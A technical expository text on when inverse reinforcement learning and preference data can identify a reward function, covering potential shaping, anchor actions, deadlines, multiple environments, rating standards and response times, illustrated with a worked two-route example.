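The observer knows everything on the right except $V$. One might hope that only the true $V$ would be consistent with the behaviour, but any numbers will do. Choose a number $v(s)$ for each state, with zero for terminal states, and use the formula to define a reward. The new action values are then $\log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s)$, and

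$$\log\sum_a e^{\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)} = v(s) + \log\sum_a \pi(a\mid s) = v(s)$$

because the probabilities add up to one. So $v$ satisfies the equations for the value function of the new reward. Those equations have only one solution when the discount factor is below 1, so $v$ is that value function, and the agent's policy is the one we started with.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) state in the first theorem of *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that, for any value function and any policy that gives every action a positive probability, exactly one reward function of states and actions produces both.

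If we replace $v$ with another function $w$, the reward for each action changes by $w(s) - v(s)$ minus the discounted average of the same difference at the next state. This is potential shaping, with $v - w$ as the potential. Noisy demonstrations therefore identify the reward for each state and action up to potential shaping. The table shows three of the rewards that fit the demonstrations in the two-route task.

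| | Original reward | Potential of 4 at Middle | Value of zero everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of Start | 3.314 | 3.314 | 0 |
| Value of Middle | 6.002 | 2.002 | 0 |
| *short* | 2 | 2 | −1.314 |
| *long* | 0 | 2 | −0.313 |
| *finish* | 6 | 2 | −0.002 |
| *quit* | 0 | −4 | −6.002 |
| Probability of *long* | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| Probability of *finish* | 0.9975 | 0.9975 | 0.9975 |

In the last column, each reward is the logarithm of the action's probability. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that this reward always fits the behaviour perfectly. Rawat and Rust call it the trivial estimator because it only restates the behaviour. Under it, every state has the same value, so the agent has no reason to plan ahead.

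Cao and colleagues confirm the size of the ambiguity by counting. With $n$ states and $k$ actions in each, there are $nk$ unknown rewards. The probabilities in each state must add up to one, so the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers. That leaves $n$ numbers free, one per state. The two-route task has four rewards and two independent probabilities, which leaves two free numbers, the values of Start and Middle.

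Unlike optimal demonstrations, noisy ones also show how much worse *short* and *quit* are than the best actions, at least given unlimited data. In practice, the larger gap, the one for *quit*, is hard to measure. In a thousand runs from Start, the agent reaches Middle about 731 times and quits about twice. About one in six datasets of this size contains no quits, and then no finite value for the gap fits the data best.

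### What the analyst must settle beforehand

The inversion assumes that the inverse temperature is known. If it isn't, the scale of the reward can't be identified either, as with single choices. Van der Laan and colleagues follow the usual practice of setting the temperature to 1. The inversion also assumes that the noise is Gumbel and that the observer knows the discount factor.

In economics, Rust had already shown that dynamic choice models are not identified in general when Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, showed exactly which assumptions identify the utilities. The analyst must fix the discount factor, the distribution of the noise, and both the current utility and the future value of one reference action. Only one set of utilities for the other actions then fits the data, but fixing these quantities differently gives another set that fits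 equally well. Magnac and Thesmar study a two-period model and say that the argument extends to any finite number of periods.

The two-route task shows how little the data constrain the discount factor. An agent that ignores the future, with rewards of 2 for *short*, 3.001 for *long*, 6 for *finish* and 0 for *quit*, behaves exactly like the original agent. Magnac and Thesmar credit Manski with the general point that some model without foresight always fits as well as a model with foresight.

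Even the ratios of gaps depend on the distribution of the noise. The same probabilities imply that the gap between *finish* and *quit* is about six times the gap between *long* and *short* if the noise is Gumbel, but only about 4.6 times if it is normal.

Some quantities can be identified without fixing the reward of a reference action. Magnac and Thesmar prove that if the discount factor and the noise distribution are known, the data determine the difference in value between two plans. In the first, the agent takes some action now, takes the reference action next, and then behaves optimally. In the second, it takes the reference action both times and then behaves optimally. With *short* and *quit* as reference actions, the first plan is *long* then *quit*, and the second is *short*. The difference in return is −2 under all three rewards in the table, although they disagree about every individual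 reward except that of *short*, on which the first two agree.

### Outcomes that depend on chance

So far the reward has depended only on the state and action. When it may also depend on the next state, we can learn only its average over next states from an agent's choices, because the agent acts before it knows the outcome. Skalse and colleagues prove that even a complete set of action values determines the reward only up to successor redistribution. We can calculate $V$ from the action values. By the Bellman equation, subtracting the discounted average of $V$ at the next state from an action's value leaves the average reward for that action, which doesn't tell us how the reward differs between next states.

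For example, an agent choosing between a certain reward of 2 and a gamble with equal chances of 4 and 0 picks each option half the time. It would do the same if the gamble always gave 2. Successor redistribution also allows any reward for outcomes that cannot occur, because they don't affect the average reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the policy of either a Boltzmann-rational or an entropy-regularised agent identifies the reward up to potential shaping and successor redistribution. Successor redistribution does not arise in the work of Cao and colleagues or of Magnac and Thesmar, because they define rewards on states and actions only.

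Recordings of a noisy agent also cover more states than recordings of an optimal one. The noisy agent takes every action with positive probability, so it eventually visits every state it can reach and reveals its policy there. If *short* gave a reward of 5, an optimal agent would never go to Middle, but the entropy-regularised agent would take the long route on about 12 percent of its runs. Skalse and colleagues show that recordings of such an agent leave only the rewards for unreachable steps completely unconstrained. For example, recordings of a driver who sometimes skids can show how the driver values the ways of getting out of a skid, as long as the model of the driver's mistakes is right.

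### An action with a known reward

The ambiguity is one free number per state, so knowing the reward of one action in each state is enough to remove it. Economists call the action with the known reward an anchor action. In Kang's example, from Rust's bus study, the anchor action is replacing the engine, and the analyst takes its cost as given.

Kang's proof uses the policy at the anchor action alone. Let $a_s$ be the anchor action in state $s$, with a known reward $r(s,a_s)$. Rearranging the formula for the reward gives

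$$V(s) = r(s,a_s) - \log\pi(a_s\mid s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\mid s,a_s\big]$$

This has the form of a Bellman equation for an agent that always takes the anchor action and receives an extra reward of $-\log\pi(a_s\mid s)$ each time. Because the discount factor is below 1, the equation has exactly one solution, $V$, and the earlier formula then gives every other reward. The extra term is large when the agent rarely takes the anchor action, since the agent must then have much better actions available.

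In the two-route task, suppose the analyst knows that *short* gives 2 and *quit* gives 0. Both actions end the task, so there is no later value to work out. The value of Middle is $0 - \log 0.00247 = 6.002$, and the value of Start is $2 - \log 0.2687 = 3.314$. With these values, the formula gives 0 for *long* and 6 for *finish*, which are the original rewards.

Van der Laan and colleagues prove that it is also enough to know the average reward in each state under some fixed reference policy, instead of the reward of a single action. The average could come from a second dataset that records actual rewards for actions drawn from that policy. In the two-route task, knowing that the rewards of *short* and *long* average 1, and that those of *finish* and *quit* average 3, would work as well as knowing the rewards of *short* and *quit*.

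Authors disagree about how strong an assumption the anchor is. Kang calls it a normalisation, not a restriction, because for any policy of this kind, some reward with the chosen anchor can reproduce it. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) adds that an arbitrary anchor is justified if the aim is only to find a reward compatible with the behaviour. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous", since a wrong anchor produces wrong rewards that still fit perfectly and may mispredict behaviour elsewhere. If the analyst set *short* to 0 instead of 2, the reward for *long* would come out as −2, and no recording of this task would reveal the error. The analyst therefore needs evidence for the anchor if the rewards are supposed to be the agent's own, but not if they only have to summarise its behaviour.

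Rawat and Rust give a case where there is some reason to believe the anchor. Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) studied readers of serialized fiction, who decide after each episode whether to read on or leave. Leaving gives a reward of zero and leads to a state where nothing more happens, whose value is also zero. The value of reaching a given point in the story is therefore $-\log$ of the probability of leaving there.

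For example, if 5 percent of readers leave at one point and 20 percent leave after the next episode, the values are 3.00 and 1.61. With a discount factor of 0.9, the immediate reward for reading the episode in between is

$$\log 0.95 + 3.00 - 0.9\times 1.61 = 1.50$$

Lee, Sudhir and Wang used neural networks to estimate rewards from the text of the chapters. They then simulated pricing policies and concluded that publishers should put paywalls at the most engaging episodes and leave weaker ones free.

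Setting the reward for leaving to zero is more credible than most such assumptions, because a reader who leaves stops paying and reading. But it also treats leaving as equally attractive at every point. If readers hate to leave on a cliffhanger, the model will overstate the reward for reading the next episode and understate the reward for reading the one that ended on the cliffhanger.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

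The ambiguity can also disappear if all actions in a state earn the same reward. A choice between two actions then depends only on where they lead, so it reveals the difference in value between the next states.

Suppose an agent can go to a warm room or a cold room at every step, its reward depends only on the room it is in, and the discount factor is 0.5. If it chooses the warm room 73.1 percent of the time, the log-odds are 1. This equals the discounted difference in value between the rooms, so the warm room must be worth 2 more than the cold one. Both rooms offer the same choices afterwards, so the reward must also be 2 higher in the warm room.

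With more states, the observer can chain such comparisons together. Cao and colleagues link two states if the agent can reach either one from the same state by choosing different actions. They also count states as linked if a chain of these links joins them. In a deterministic environment, they prove that the reward is identified up to one added constant exactly when all the states are linked. This condition resembles the connected graph of comparisons needed for single options. It also covers environments with chance if, in each state, the agent has at least as many actions with linearly independent outcome probabilities as there are possible next states.

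An agent that alternates between home and work fails the test. Suppose it chooses between two flats each evening and two offices each morning, so its choices never compare a flat with an office. With a discount factor of 0.5, raising the reward of both flats by 1 and lowering that of both offices by 2 does not change its behaviour, because the gain from each flat cancels the discounted loss from the office that follows.

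Fu, Luo and Levine had proposed a similar condition for their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to separate the reward from a shaping term. Cao and colleagues point out that the earlier condition was stated unclearly with regard to the role of the actions, and that on some readings the condition is not enough to identify the reward.

Unlike an anchor, a state-only reward restricts the behaviour the model can fit, so the data can contradict it. At Middle, *finish* and *quit* both end the task, so a state-only reward would make them equally likely, but the agent chooses *finish* 99.75 percent of the time. Rawat and Rust note that the restriction rarely suits economics, where the utility of buying something usually depends on the action because the buyer has to pay.

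### Behaviour close to a deadline

Rewards that depend on the action can still be identifiable when the task has a known deadline. An agent with one step left has no later rewards to consider, so its choices reveal immediate rewards. Its earlier choices also depend on the value of later steps, and comparing them with its final choices separates immediate reward from future value.

With only one step left before time runs out, the agent in the two-route task chooses *long* with probability 0.119, because *long* itself earns 0 and *short* earns 2. With two steps left, the probability is 0.731. The log-odds of choosing *long* are therefore 3.001 higher with two steps left (1.001 instead of −2), and this difference must be half the value of Middle. So Middle has a value of 6.002, which gives rewards of 6 for *finish* and 0 for *quit*. As with comparisons of single steps, the choice made with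 one step left rules out the reward with a potential of 4 at Middle. Only a constant shared by *short* and *long* remains undetermined, because the agent can't return to Start and so never chooses whether to be there.

*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) gives a condition under which a deadline makes the reward identifiable up to a constant added to every reward. The result assumes a deterministic environment, one starting state and rewards that do not change over time. It uses a graph with a node for every state-action pair and an arrow from one pair to another wherever the second can follow the first. If every node can be reached from every other, the reward is identifiable for some long enough deadline exactly when the graph is aperiodic, meaning that no whole number above 1 divides the length of every cycle.

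The agent that alternates between flats and offices has only cycles of even length, so it fails this test too. Letting it stay put for a step adds a cycle of length one, which is enough to pass. Kim and colleagues imagine a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values in a maze of cheese, scents and traps, and they advise giving the mouse somewhere it can stay still.

When transitions involve chance, the graph alone does not determine whether the reward can be identified. If the next state is completely random whatever the agent does, an entropy-regularised agent picks its actions uniformly even when one state has a reward 10 higher than the rest, so its behaviour does not reveal the difference. Cao and colleagues extend the result to environments with chance by adding a condition on how varied the effects of the actions are, assuming that the observer knows any reward given at the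 deadline.

In *Learning True Objectives*, Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024) give a test of identifiability that runs in polynomial time. They tried it on a grid of 25 squares with a deadline of 15 steps, where an agent's move succeeded 90 percent of the time and was otherwise random. The reward was identifiable up to a constant when the agent could stay in the same square, but not when they removed that option. If the squares are coloured like a chessboard, every move then goes from a light square to a dark one or back, so the agent alternates like the commuter.

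These results require the agent to know the deadline and plan for it. The observer must record many complete runs to see how behaviour changes as the deadline approaches, because averaging the policy over all time steps hides that change. Observing the same agent with a different discount factor, or in another environment, can also separate present rewards from future ones.

### How trajectory comparisons differ

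In the two-route task, noisy demonstrations and logit comparisons of full trajectories from Start rule out the same rewards, because the task has one starting state and deterministic transitions. In general, comparisons reveal more about the reward, even when both kinds of data have the same known inverse temperature, and Skalse and colleagues describe the exact difference.

| | Noisy demonstrations | Logit comparisons of full trajectories |
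|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping | Any potential | Only potentials that are equal in all starting states |
| Successor redistribution among reachable steps | Not detected | Detected, except where it is also permitted shaping |
| Rewards for unreachable steps | Free | Free |

The first row matters when runs can begin in several states. An agent that starts some runs at Start and others at Middle never chooses between the two, so its actions cannot show which starting state it prefers. Comparisons between runs from the two states provide that information.

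The second row matters when outcomes depend on chance. The agent that chose between a certain 2 and a gamble took each option half the time, both when the gamble paid either 4 or 0 and when it always paid 2. A judge, however, sees how the gamble turned out. The judge prefers a win of 4 to the certain reward 88.1 percent of the time, but if the gamble always pays 2, the judge prefers its outcome only 50 percent of the time.

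## Data from several environments, several agents or several kinds of question

A noisy agent's behaviour in one environment leaves one number per state undetermined, because each choice depends on both the immediate reward and the value of what comes next. A different environment weights the two differently. Suppose that in a second version of the two-route task, *long* reaches Middle only half the time and otherwise ends the task. The rewards stay the same, and each depends only on the state and action, so the agent gets the reward for *long* wherever it ends up.

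| Probability that the agent takes *long* | Original reward | Potential of 4 at Middle |
|---|---|---|
| *Long* always reaches Middle | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| *Long* reaches Middle half the time | 0.378 | 0.623 |

In the first environment, the shaped reward's extra 2 for *long* exactly offsets the 4 it takes away at Middle. In the second, the agent reaches Middle only half the time, so it expects to lose only 1. That leaves an expected net gain of 1, which raises the log-odds of *long* by 1.

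An observer can use the two environments to work out the reward. If $V$ is the value of Middle, the log-odds of *long* are

$$r_{\text{long}} - r_{\text{short}} + 0.5\,V = 1.0012, \qquad r_{\text{long}} - r_{\text{short}} + 0.25\,V = -0.4994$$

Subtracting gives $V = 6.002$, so *finish* earns 6, *quit* earns 0, and *long* earns 2 less than *short*. As with a known deadline, only a constant shared by *short* and *long* remains undetermined.

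All of this assumes that the reward depends only on the state and action. If it could also depend on the next state, *long* would have one reward for reaching Middle and another for ending the task. Shaping would add 2 to the first and nothing to the second, and the agent would take *long* with probability 0.378 under both the original and shaped reward functions. The shaping formula of Ng and colleagues preserves behaviour whatever the transition probabilities are, so data from any number of environments with the same discount factor cannot distinguish the two functions.

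Changing the transition probabilities can still reveal successor redistribution. The agent that was indifferent between a certain 2 and an even gamble on 4 or 0 would choose the gamble 73.1 percent of the time if the chance of winning rose to 75 percent. If both outcomes of the gamble paid 2 instead, the agent would still choose it half the time. In all the results below, rewards depend on states and actions, or on states alone.

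### Two discount factors or two sets of transitions

Cao and colleagues turn the example into a general result. Take two entropy-regularised agents with the same reward function, and let $v$ and $w$ be their value functions. Each agent's behaviour and values determine the reward, and the two answers must agree:

$$\log\pi_1(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma_1\mathbb{E}_1[v(s')] = \log\pi_2(a\mid s) + w(s) - \gamma_2\mathbb{E}_2[w(s')]$$

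There is one such equation for every state and action, but only two unknowns per state. The equations can never determine the reward completely, because adding the same constant to it in every state doesn't change behaviour. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if only this constant remains undetermined, and prove that the two agents then identify the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition more simply. Identification fails if shaping the reward with one potential in the first environment and a different potential in the second can produce the same new reward in both.

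The environments can be identical if one agent is more patient than the other. In the original two-route task, an agent with a discount factor of 0.25 takes *long* with probability 0.378, the same as the agent that reaches Middle half the time, because halving the weight on future reward has the same effect here as halving the chance of reaching Middle.

Cao and colleagues tested this on a randomly generated task with 10 states and 5 actions. They first fitted a reward to the exact policy of an agent with a discount factor of 0.95, running the fitting program from six random starting points. Each run reproduced the policy almost perfectly but did not recover the true reward. When they added the policy of an agent with a discount factor of 0.25, the program consistently recovered the true reward up to a constant, with numerical errors about a tenth as large as the earlier errors.

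Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that the value-distinguishing condition is hard to check, and that Cao and colleagues did not check it in their experiments. They replace it with an equivalent condition that a computer can test. Let $T^i_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

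$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix} = 2n-1$$

The rank is the number of independent constraints on the $2n$ unknown values. The two versions of the two-route task have three states, including the end, so the required rank is 5. The actual rank is only 4, because the constraint that would fix the constant at Start is missing.

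If only the discount factors differ, the test is whether the agent's actions have sufficiently varied effects, which is the same condition that identifies a state-only reward from a single agent. The commuter who alternates between flats and offices does not meet this condition, so watching a less patient commuter with the same routine would not help.

Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random tasks with 18 states and 5 actions, and all of them passed the rank test with a rank of 35, the highest possible. A grid of 100 squares also passed when the agents' moves were random 40 percent of the time in one environment and 20 percent in the other, as did a single grid with two discount factors.

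### What no agent can influence

Many realistic tasks fail the test because part of the state changes regardless of what the agent does. Suppose a farmer's reward is 5 higher on rainy days. The farmer can't affect the weather, so the extra 5 raises the value of every plan equally and doesn't influence any choice. Rolland and colleagues prove that a reward is never identifiable, even up to a constant, when the state includes such an exogenous variable. This remains true with more agents, or with agents in different climates.

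One of their examples models a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies randomly. The model has 20 levels of capital and 20 of productivity, which makes 400 states. For two firms facing different amounts of randomness, the rank was 552, well below the 799 needed.

Restricting the form of the reward solved the problem. Rolland and colleagues assumed that the firm's reward was a weighted sum of its sales, its capital after depreciation and its investment. No such sum can add a constant or a bonus for high productivity alone. The corresponding test showed that data from the two firms identify the reward exactly, including its zero point. But the result depends on the list of features being complete. If the owner also enjoys boom years for their own sake, the model cannot represent this, and the choices would not reveal the omission.

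### Environments that barely differ

A rank is either high enough or not, so it is a poor guide when data are limited. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states, 0 and 1, two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. The reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In the first environment, the agent moves to state 0 with probability 0.75 whatever it does. In the second, this probability is 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises it by a small amount $b$.

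The rank condition holds for every positive $b$. But when $b$ is tiny, actions hardly matter in either environment, so both agents act almost at random. The opposite reward, which gives the agent −1 for being in state 1, fits the first agent's behavior perfectly and the second's almost perfectly. With $b = 0.01$, the second agent takes the unusual action 49.8 percent of the time under the true reward and 50.2 percent under the opposite one. Separating these rates by two standard errors would take about 49,000 visits to state 0.

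Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure how different the environments are. For each environment, the changes to the reward that leave behaviour the same form a flat surface in the space of all reward functions. Data from two agents in different environments rule out every change except those that lie in both surfaces. A small error in estimating each agent's behaviour changes the inferred reward only a little if the surfaces cross at a wide angle, but can change it a lot if they are almost parallel. Similarly, when two lines are nearly parallel, moving one slightly can shift their crossing point a long way.

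In higher dimensions a pair of surfaces has several angles between them, called principal angles. The first is always zero, because both surfaces contain the constant rewards. The second, $\theta$, determines how much the errors grow. If the data pin down the reward to within a distance $e$ in each environment, ignoring changes undetectable there, then the two together pin it down, up to a constant, to within

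$$\frac{e}{\sin(\theta/2)}$$

At an angle of 60 degrees the error at most doubles, while at 2 degrees it can be multiplied by 57. Both angles satisfy the rank condition, which requires only that the angle is not zero. Cao and colleagues had already made much the same point, warning that their system of equations needs to be well conditioned when policies are estimated from data.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the idea on a 6-by-6 grid where wind sometimes pushes the agent an extra square. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. The researchers varied the chance of a gust from 1 percent to 100 percent and the number of recorded runs per expert from a thousand to a million. Raising the chance of a gust made the angle larger. The learned reward was closer to the true one when gusts were more likely or there were more runs. When gusts were rare, the result depended heavily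 on the random reward the learning program started from.

Errors in the observer's knowledge of the environment cause a similar problem, because a tiny error in an estimated transition probability can make a matrix pass the rank test when the true one fails. Rolland and colleagues give a safer test, which uses the matrix's second-smallest singular value to measure how close the matrix is to failing. If each estimated transition matrix is within $\epsilon$ of the true one, this singular value must exceed $\epsilon\sqrt{2k}$ times the larger discount factor, where $k$ is the number of actions. With four actions, an error of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold is about 0.025.

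### Choosing what the agent faces next

An observer who can design environments can learn a lot even from an agent that never makes mistakes. Suppose the observer can set $p$, the chance that *long* reaches Middle. Under the original reward, *long* is worth $3p$ to an optimal agent and *short* is worth 2, so the agent switches from *short* to *long* when $p$ passes 2/3. To find this switching point, the observer can set $p$ to one half, see which route the agent takes, and keep halving the range. Ten environments locate the point to within a thousandth.

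This is the same 2/3 at which the judge of lotteries was indifferent, and it provides the same kind of information. The observer learns that the gap between *short* and *long* is a third of the reward for *finish*, whereas the original environment showed only that *long* was the better route.

Amin and Singh proposed this kind of experiment in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They distinguish representational ambiguity, which they consider superficial, from experimental ambiguity, which comes from watching the agent in too few environments. In their setting, an observer who can put the agent in any environment can identify a reward defined on $d$ states to within $\epsilon$ after a number of environments proportional to $\log(d/\epsilon)$. As Cao and colleagues note, the reward's scale and zero remain undetermined because the demonstrator is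 not noisy. For observers with a limited choice of environments, Amin and Singh give a greedy algorithm that chooses each environment to shrink the set of possible rewards as much as possible.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do the same for noisy experts. Their method first visits each available environment in turn. Once it has a rough estimate of the reward, it chooses the environment where the expert's behaviour would be most sensitive to the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. They prove that, after this warm-up, the rate at which the error shrinks does not depend on the number of available environments.

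One experiment used sets of 100 mazes, each with 49 squares and three goals of unknown value. Choosing mazes actively from the start did as well after 20 demonstrations as visiting them in turn did after 100. The version with the warm-up, the one the proof covers, caught up only after about 60. Active choice brought no benefit when all the environments carried the same information.

The method often picked mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. Demonstrations in such mazes can still be useful. If the maze is open, the expert wanders at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach have the same reward.

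Villin and colleagues assume that the inverse temperature is known and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Like everyone who combines environments, they also assume that the reward stays the same when the environment changes. A driver may slow down in snow because the stopping distance is longer, or because snow is frightening. If fear is the reason, the reward has changed, and an observer who assumes it is fixed will attribute the slower driving to the wrong cause.

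### When the discount factor is unknown

The results so far require the observer to know each agent's discount factor. An observer who doesn't know it can't distinguish the agent in the original two-route task from one that ignores the future and receives a reward of 3.001 for *long*.

The second environment rules that agent out. When the chance of reaching Middle falls to a half, an agent who doesn't care about Middle would still take *long* with probability 0.731, but the original agent takes it with probability 0.378. The two environments together determine the discounted value of Middle, $\gamma V = 3.001$, but not $\gamma$ and $V$ separately. A discount factor of 0.5 with a value of 6.002 fits as well as a discount factor of 0.25 with a value of 12.005.

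Knowing one reward is enough to identify the discount factor $\gamma$ here. If the observer knows that *quit* earns nothing, the frequency of quitting gives $V = 6.002$, so $\gamma$ must be 0.5. The observer therefore needs a change that affects the rewards the agent can expect later but not its immediate rewards, and a way to determine the size of those later rewards. Economists call the first requirement an exclusion restriction. Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord (2020) studied such restrictions for dynamic discrete choice models, requiring certain immediate utilities to be equal. In longer tasks, the value of the future also depends on $\gamma$, so the resulting equation can have more than one solution.

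Comparisons can identify the discount factor $\gamma$ more directly. A judge first compares *finish* with *quit*, then compares the same two endings one step later, as *long* followed by *finish* and *long* followed by *quit*. The log-odds are $6\beta$ for the first pair and $6\gamma\beta$ for the second, so dividing the second by the first gives $\gamma$, whether or not $\beta$ is known. This assumes that the judge is equally noisy about both pairs and discounts later steps in a clip as the agent would. The second assumption is doubtful when clips last only a second or two, since a viewer then has little reason to discount the end.

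### Combining sources with different gaps

Different kinds of question about one environment can also complement each other. Skalse and colleagues prove that two data sources together are strictly more informative than either alone if neither is at least as informative as the other. This is because each source distinguishes some pair of rewards that the other can't.

Comparisons of single steps and comparisons of full trajectories are such a pair. In the two-route task, the first leave a constant $c$ free, and the second leave the numbers $t$ and $k$. A reward that fits both must satisfy

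$$2 + c = 2 - k, \qquad c = t - k, \qquad 6 + c = 6 - 2t, \qquad c = -2t$$

The first two equations give $t = 0$, the third then gives $c = 0$, and so $k = 0$. This fixes all four rewards, although each kind of comparison alone was consistent with infinitely many reward functions. If the judge's noise level is unknown, only the scale of the rewards is undetermined, even if the judge is noisier about one kind of comparison than about the other.

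Adding a different kind of data does not always help. For example, noisy demonstrations would not narrow the set of rewards consistent with logit comparisons of full trajectories from the same starting states. Skalse and colleagues remark that most data sources seem to have similar kinds of ambiguity within one environment, and suggest using several environments instead. Demonstrations may still reduce estimation error when the dataset is small.

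Combining sources also requires that the same reward function explain all of them. A driver may speed but prefer clips of cars that keep to the limit. A single reward function fitted to both will be a compromise that describes neither the driving nor the preferences.

### Ratings against a fixed standard

Comparisons can't show whether both options are good or both are bad, but a rating can. If an annotator also says whether each answer is acceptable, this in effect compares every answer with a common standard $\tau$. In a logit model with known noise, an answer with reward $r$ passes with probability $\sigma(r-\tau)$, so its pass rate gives its reward relative to $\tau$. This removes the free constant for each prompt and makes rewards comparable across prompts.

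One standard is not enough if some answers divide opinion more than others. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study a model in which an answer's utility follows a normal distribution with its own mean $r$ and standard deviation $s$. The first of two answers wins with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is here the cumulative normal distribution, not a potential. Adding a constant to both means, or multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number, leaves this probability unchanged. Comparisons therefore can't identify the size of the disagreement in absolute terms.

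Fang and colleagues prove that two fixed standards, $\tau_1 < \tau_2$, are enough. If an answer passes them with probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$, and $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the corresponding points on the normal curve, then

$$s = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1$$

Suppose the standards are at 0 and 1. An answer that passes the first 84.1 percent of the time and the second 50 percent has $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so its mean and standard deviation are both 1. An answer that passes the first 69.1 percent of the time and the second 50 percent has the same mean but a standard deviation of 2. Comparing the two answers with each other would not reveal this difference, because each would win half the time.

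The numbers 0 and 1 are an arbitrary choice of zero and unit. The substantive assumptions are that the utilities are normally distributed, that each standard means the same thing for every prompt and annotator, and that ratings and comparisons reflect the same utility. An annotator who expects more from an answer about geography than from a poem would violate the second assumption, and the zero would again differ between prompts.

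Existing preference datasets rarely include such ratings, so Fang and colleagues made their own. They scored the answers with an existing reward model or with language models as judges, and put the two standards at a low and a high quantile of the scores. The labels improved their reward models on four datasets in which annotators often disagreed. That is good evidence that the labels are useful, but not that the resulting zero reflects what people think. The zero comes from whatever produced the scores, and training a reward model only on comparisons within prompts doesn't determine a zero.

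### Response times

How long someone takes to answer may also show how strong the preference is. In the earlier example of a risky action, an infallible judge's choices could not distinguish a win of 11 from a win of 9. If the judge answers faster when the gap is larger, and the win is worth 11, they will choose the win over the safe outcome faster than they choose the safe outcome over the loss of 10. If the win is worth 9, they will choose it more slowly. Which answer is faster therefore shows whether an even gamble between the win and the loss is worth taking.

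An observer who knows the order of many such gaps can learn much more. If A beats B, B beats C, and the first gap is larger, then B lies below the midpoint between A and C. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that, under reasonable assumptions, a complete ranking of the gaps identifies utility up to the choice of zero and unit.

Response times also depend on things such as the annotator's reading speed and the length of the answers. ResponseRank therefore ranks response times only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those made by one annotator. It fits utilities so that chosen options tend to have higher utility than rejected ones, and quicker choices within each group tend to have larger utility gaps. It doesn't need a formula to convert seconds into utility. If each group contains only one comparison, there are no times to rank, and the method becomes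 the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

In tests with simulated choices, Kaufmann and colleagues gave each group of comparisons its own response speed, so times from different groups were not directly comparable. Using only 61 to 83 percent of the data, ResponseRank did as well as the Bradley-Terry model. This advantage disappeared when they shuffled the response times, so it came from the times.

The simulations assumed that stronger preferences produce faster answers, so these tests show what can be gained if that is true. The experiments on language models measured preference strength by agreement between annotators, and those on control tasks measured it by simulated returns, so neither tested human response times.

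In economics, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) showed that the distribution of response times can reveal which of two options a person prefers without any assumption about the shape of the noise in their choices. They still have to assume that people decide faster when the difference in utility is larger. An annotator who hurries through hard comparisons would make weak preferences look strong.

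## When the link from reward to choice is unknown or wrong

Every identification result so far relies on a choice model, the rule by which a reward function produces choices. The observer uses that rule to work backwards from choices to the reward function. If the rule is wrong, the inferred reward usually will be too, and more data will make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

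### Noise of unknown shape

Suppose again that A beats B with probability 0.731 and B beats C with probability 0.881. Under logit noise, the utility gap between B and C is 2.00 times the gap between A and B, and A should beat C with probability 0.953. Under normal noise, the ratio is about 1.92 and the predicted probability is 0.964. But if we know nothing about the noise, any probability above 0.881 that A beats C fits some increasing curve that links utility gaps to win rates. We can then learn from these three options only that the gap between B and C is the larger one.

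Comparing more options helps identify utility. In *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958), Gérard Debreu assumed, in effect, that the win rate depends only on the utility gap and rises with it, so equal win rates mean equal gaps. If B beats some option D exactly as often as D beats C, D must lie halfway between B and C, whatever the noise distribution. B would beat this midpoint 73.1 percent of the time under logit noise and 72.2 percent under normal noise. Debreu proved that comparisons identify utility up to its zero and unit if the options are rich enough to supply every intermediate win rate.

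The two-route task has no such midpoints because it has only three trajectories from Start. Lotteries can supply them, and the earlier indifference point of two thirds gives the same ratio of gaps under any noise that favours neither option.

Choices from menus of three or more options can reveal the shape of the noise. John Yellott proved in 1977 that, if the noise terms are independent and share one distribution, only Gumbel noise gives the logit formula on such menus. Pairwise choices cannot distinguish Gumbel noise from its mirror image, which has its long tail on the left, because both produce the same win rate for every pair. But with utilities of 3, 2 and 0, a person choosing among all three options picks the best one 70.5 percent of the time under Gumbel noise and 72.6 percent under its mirror image.

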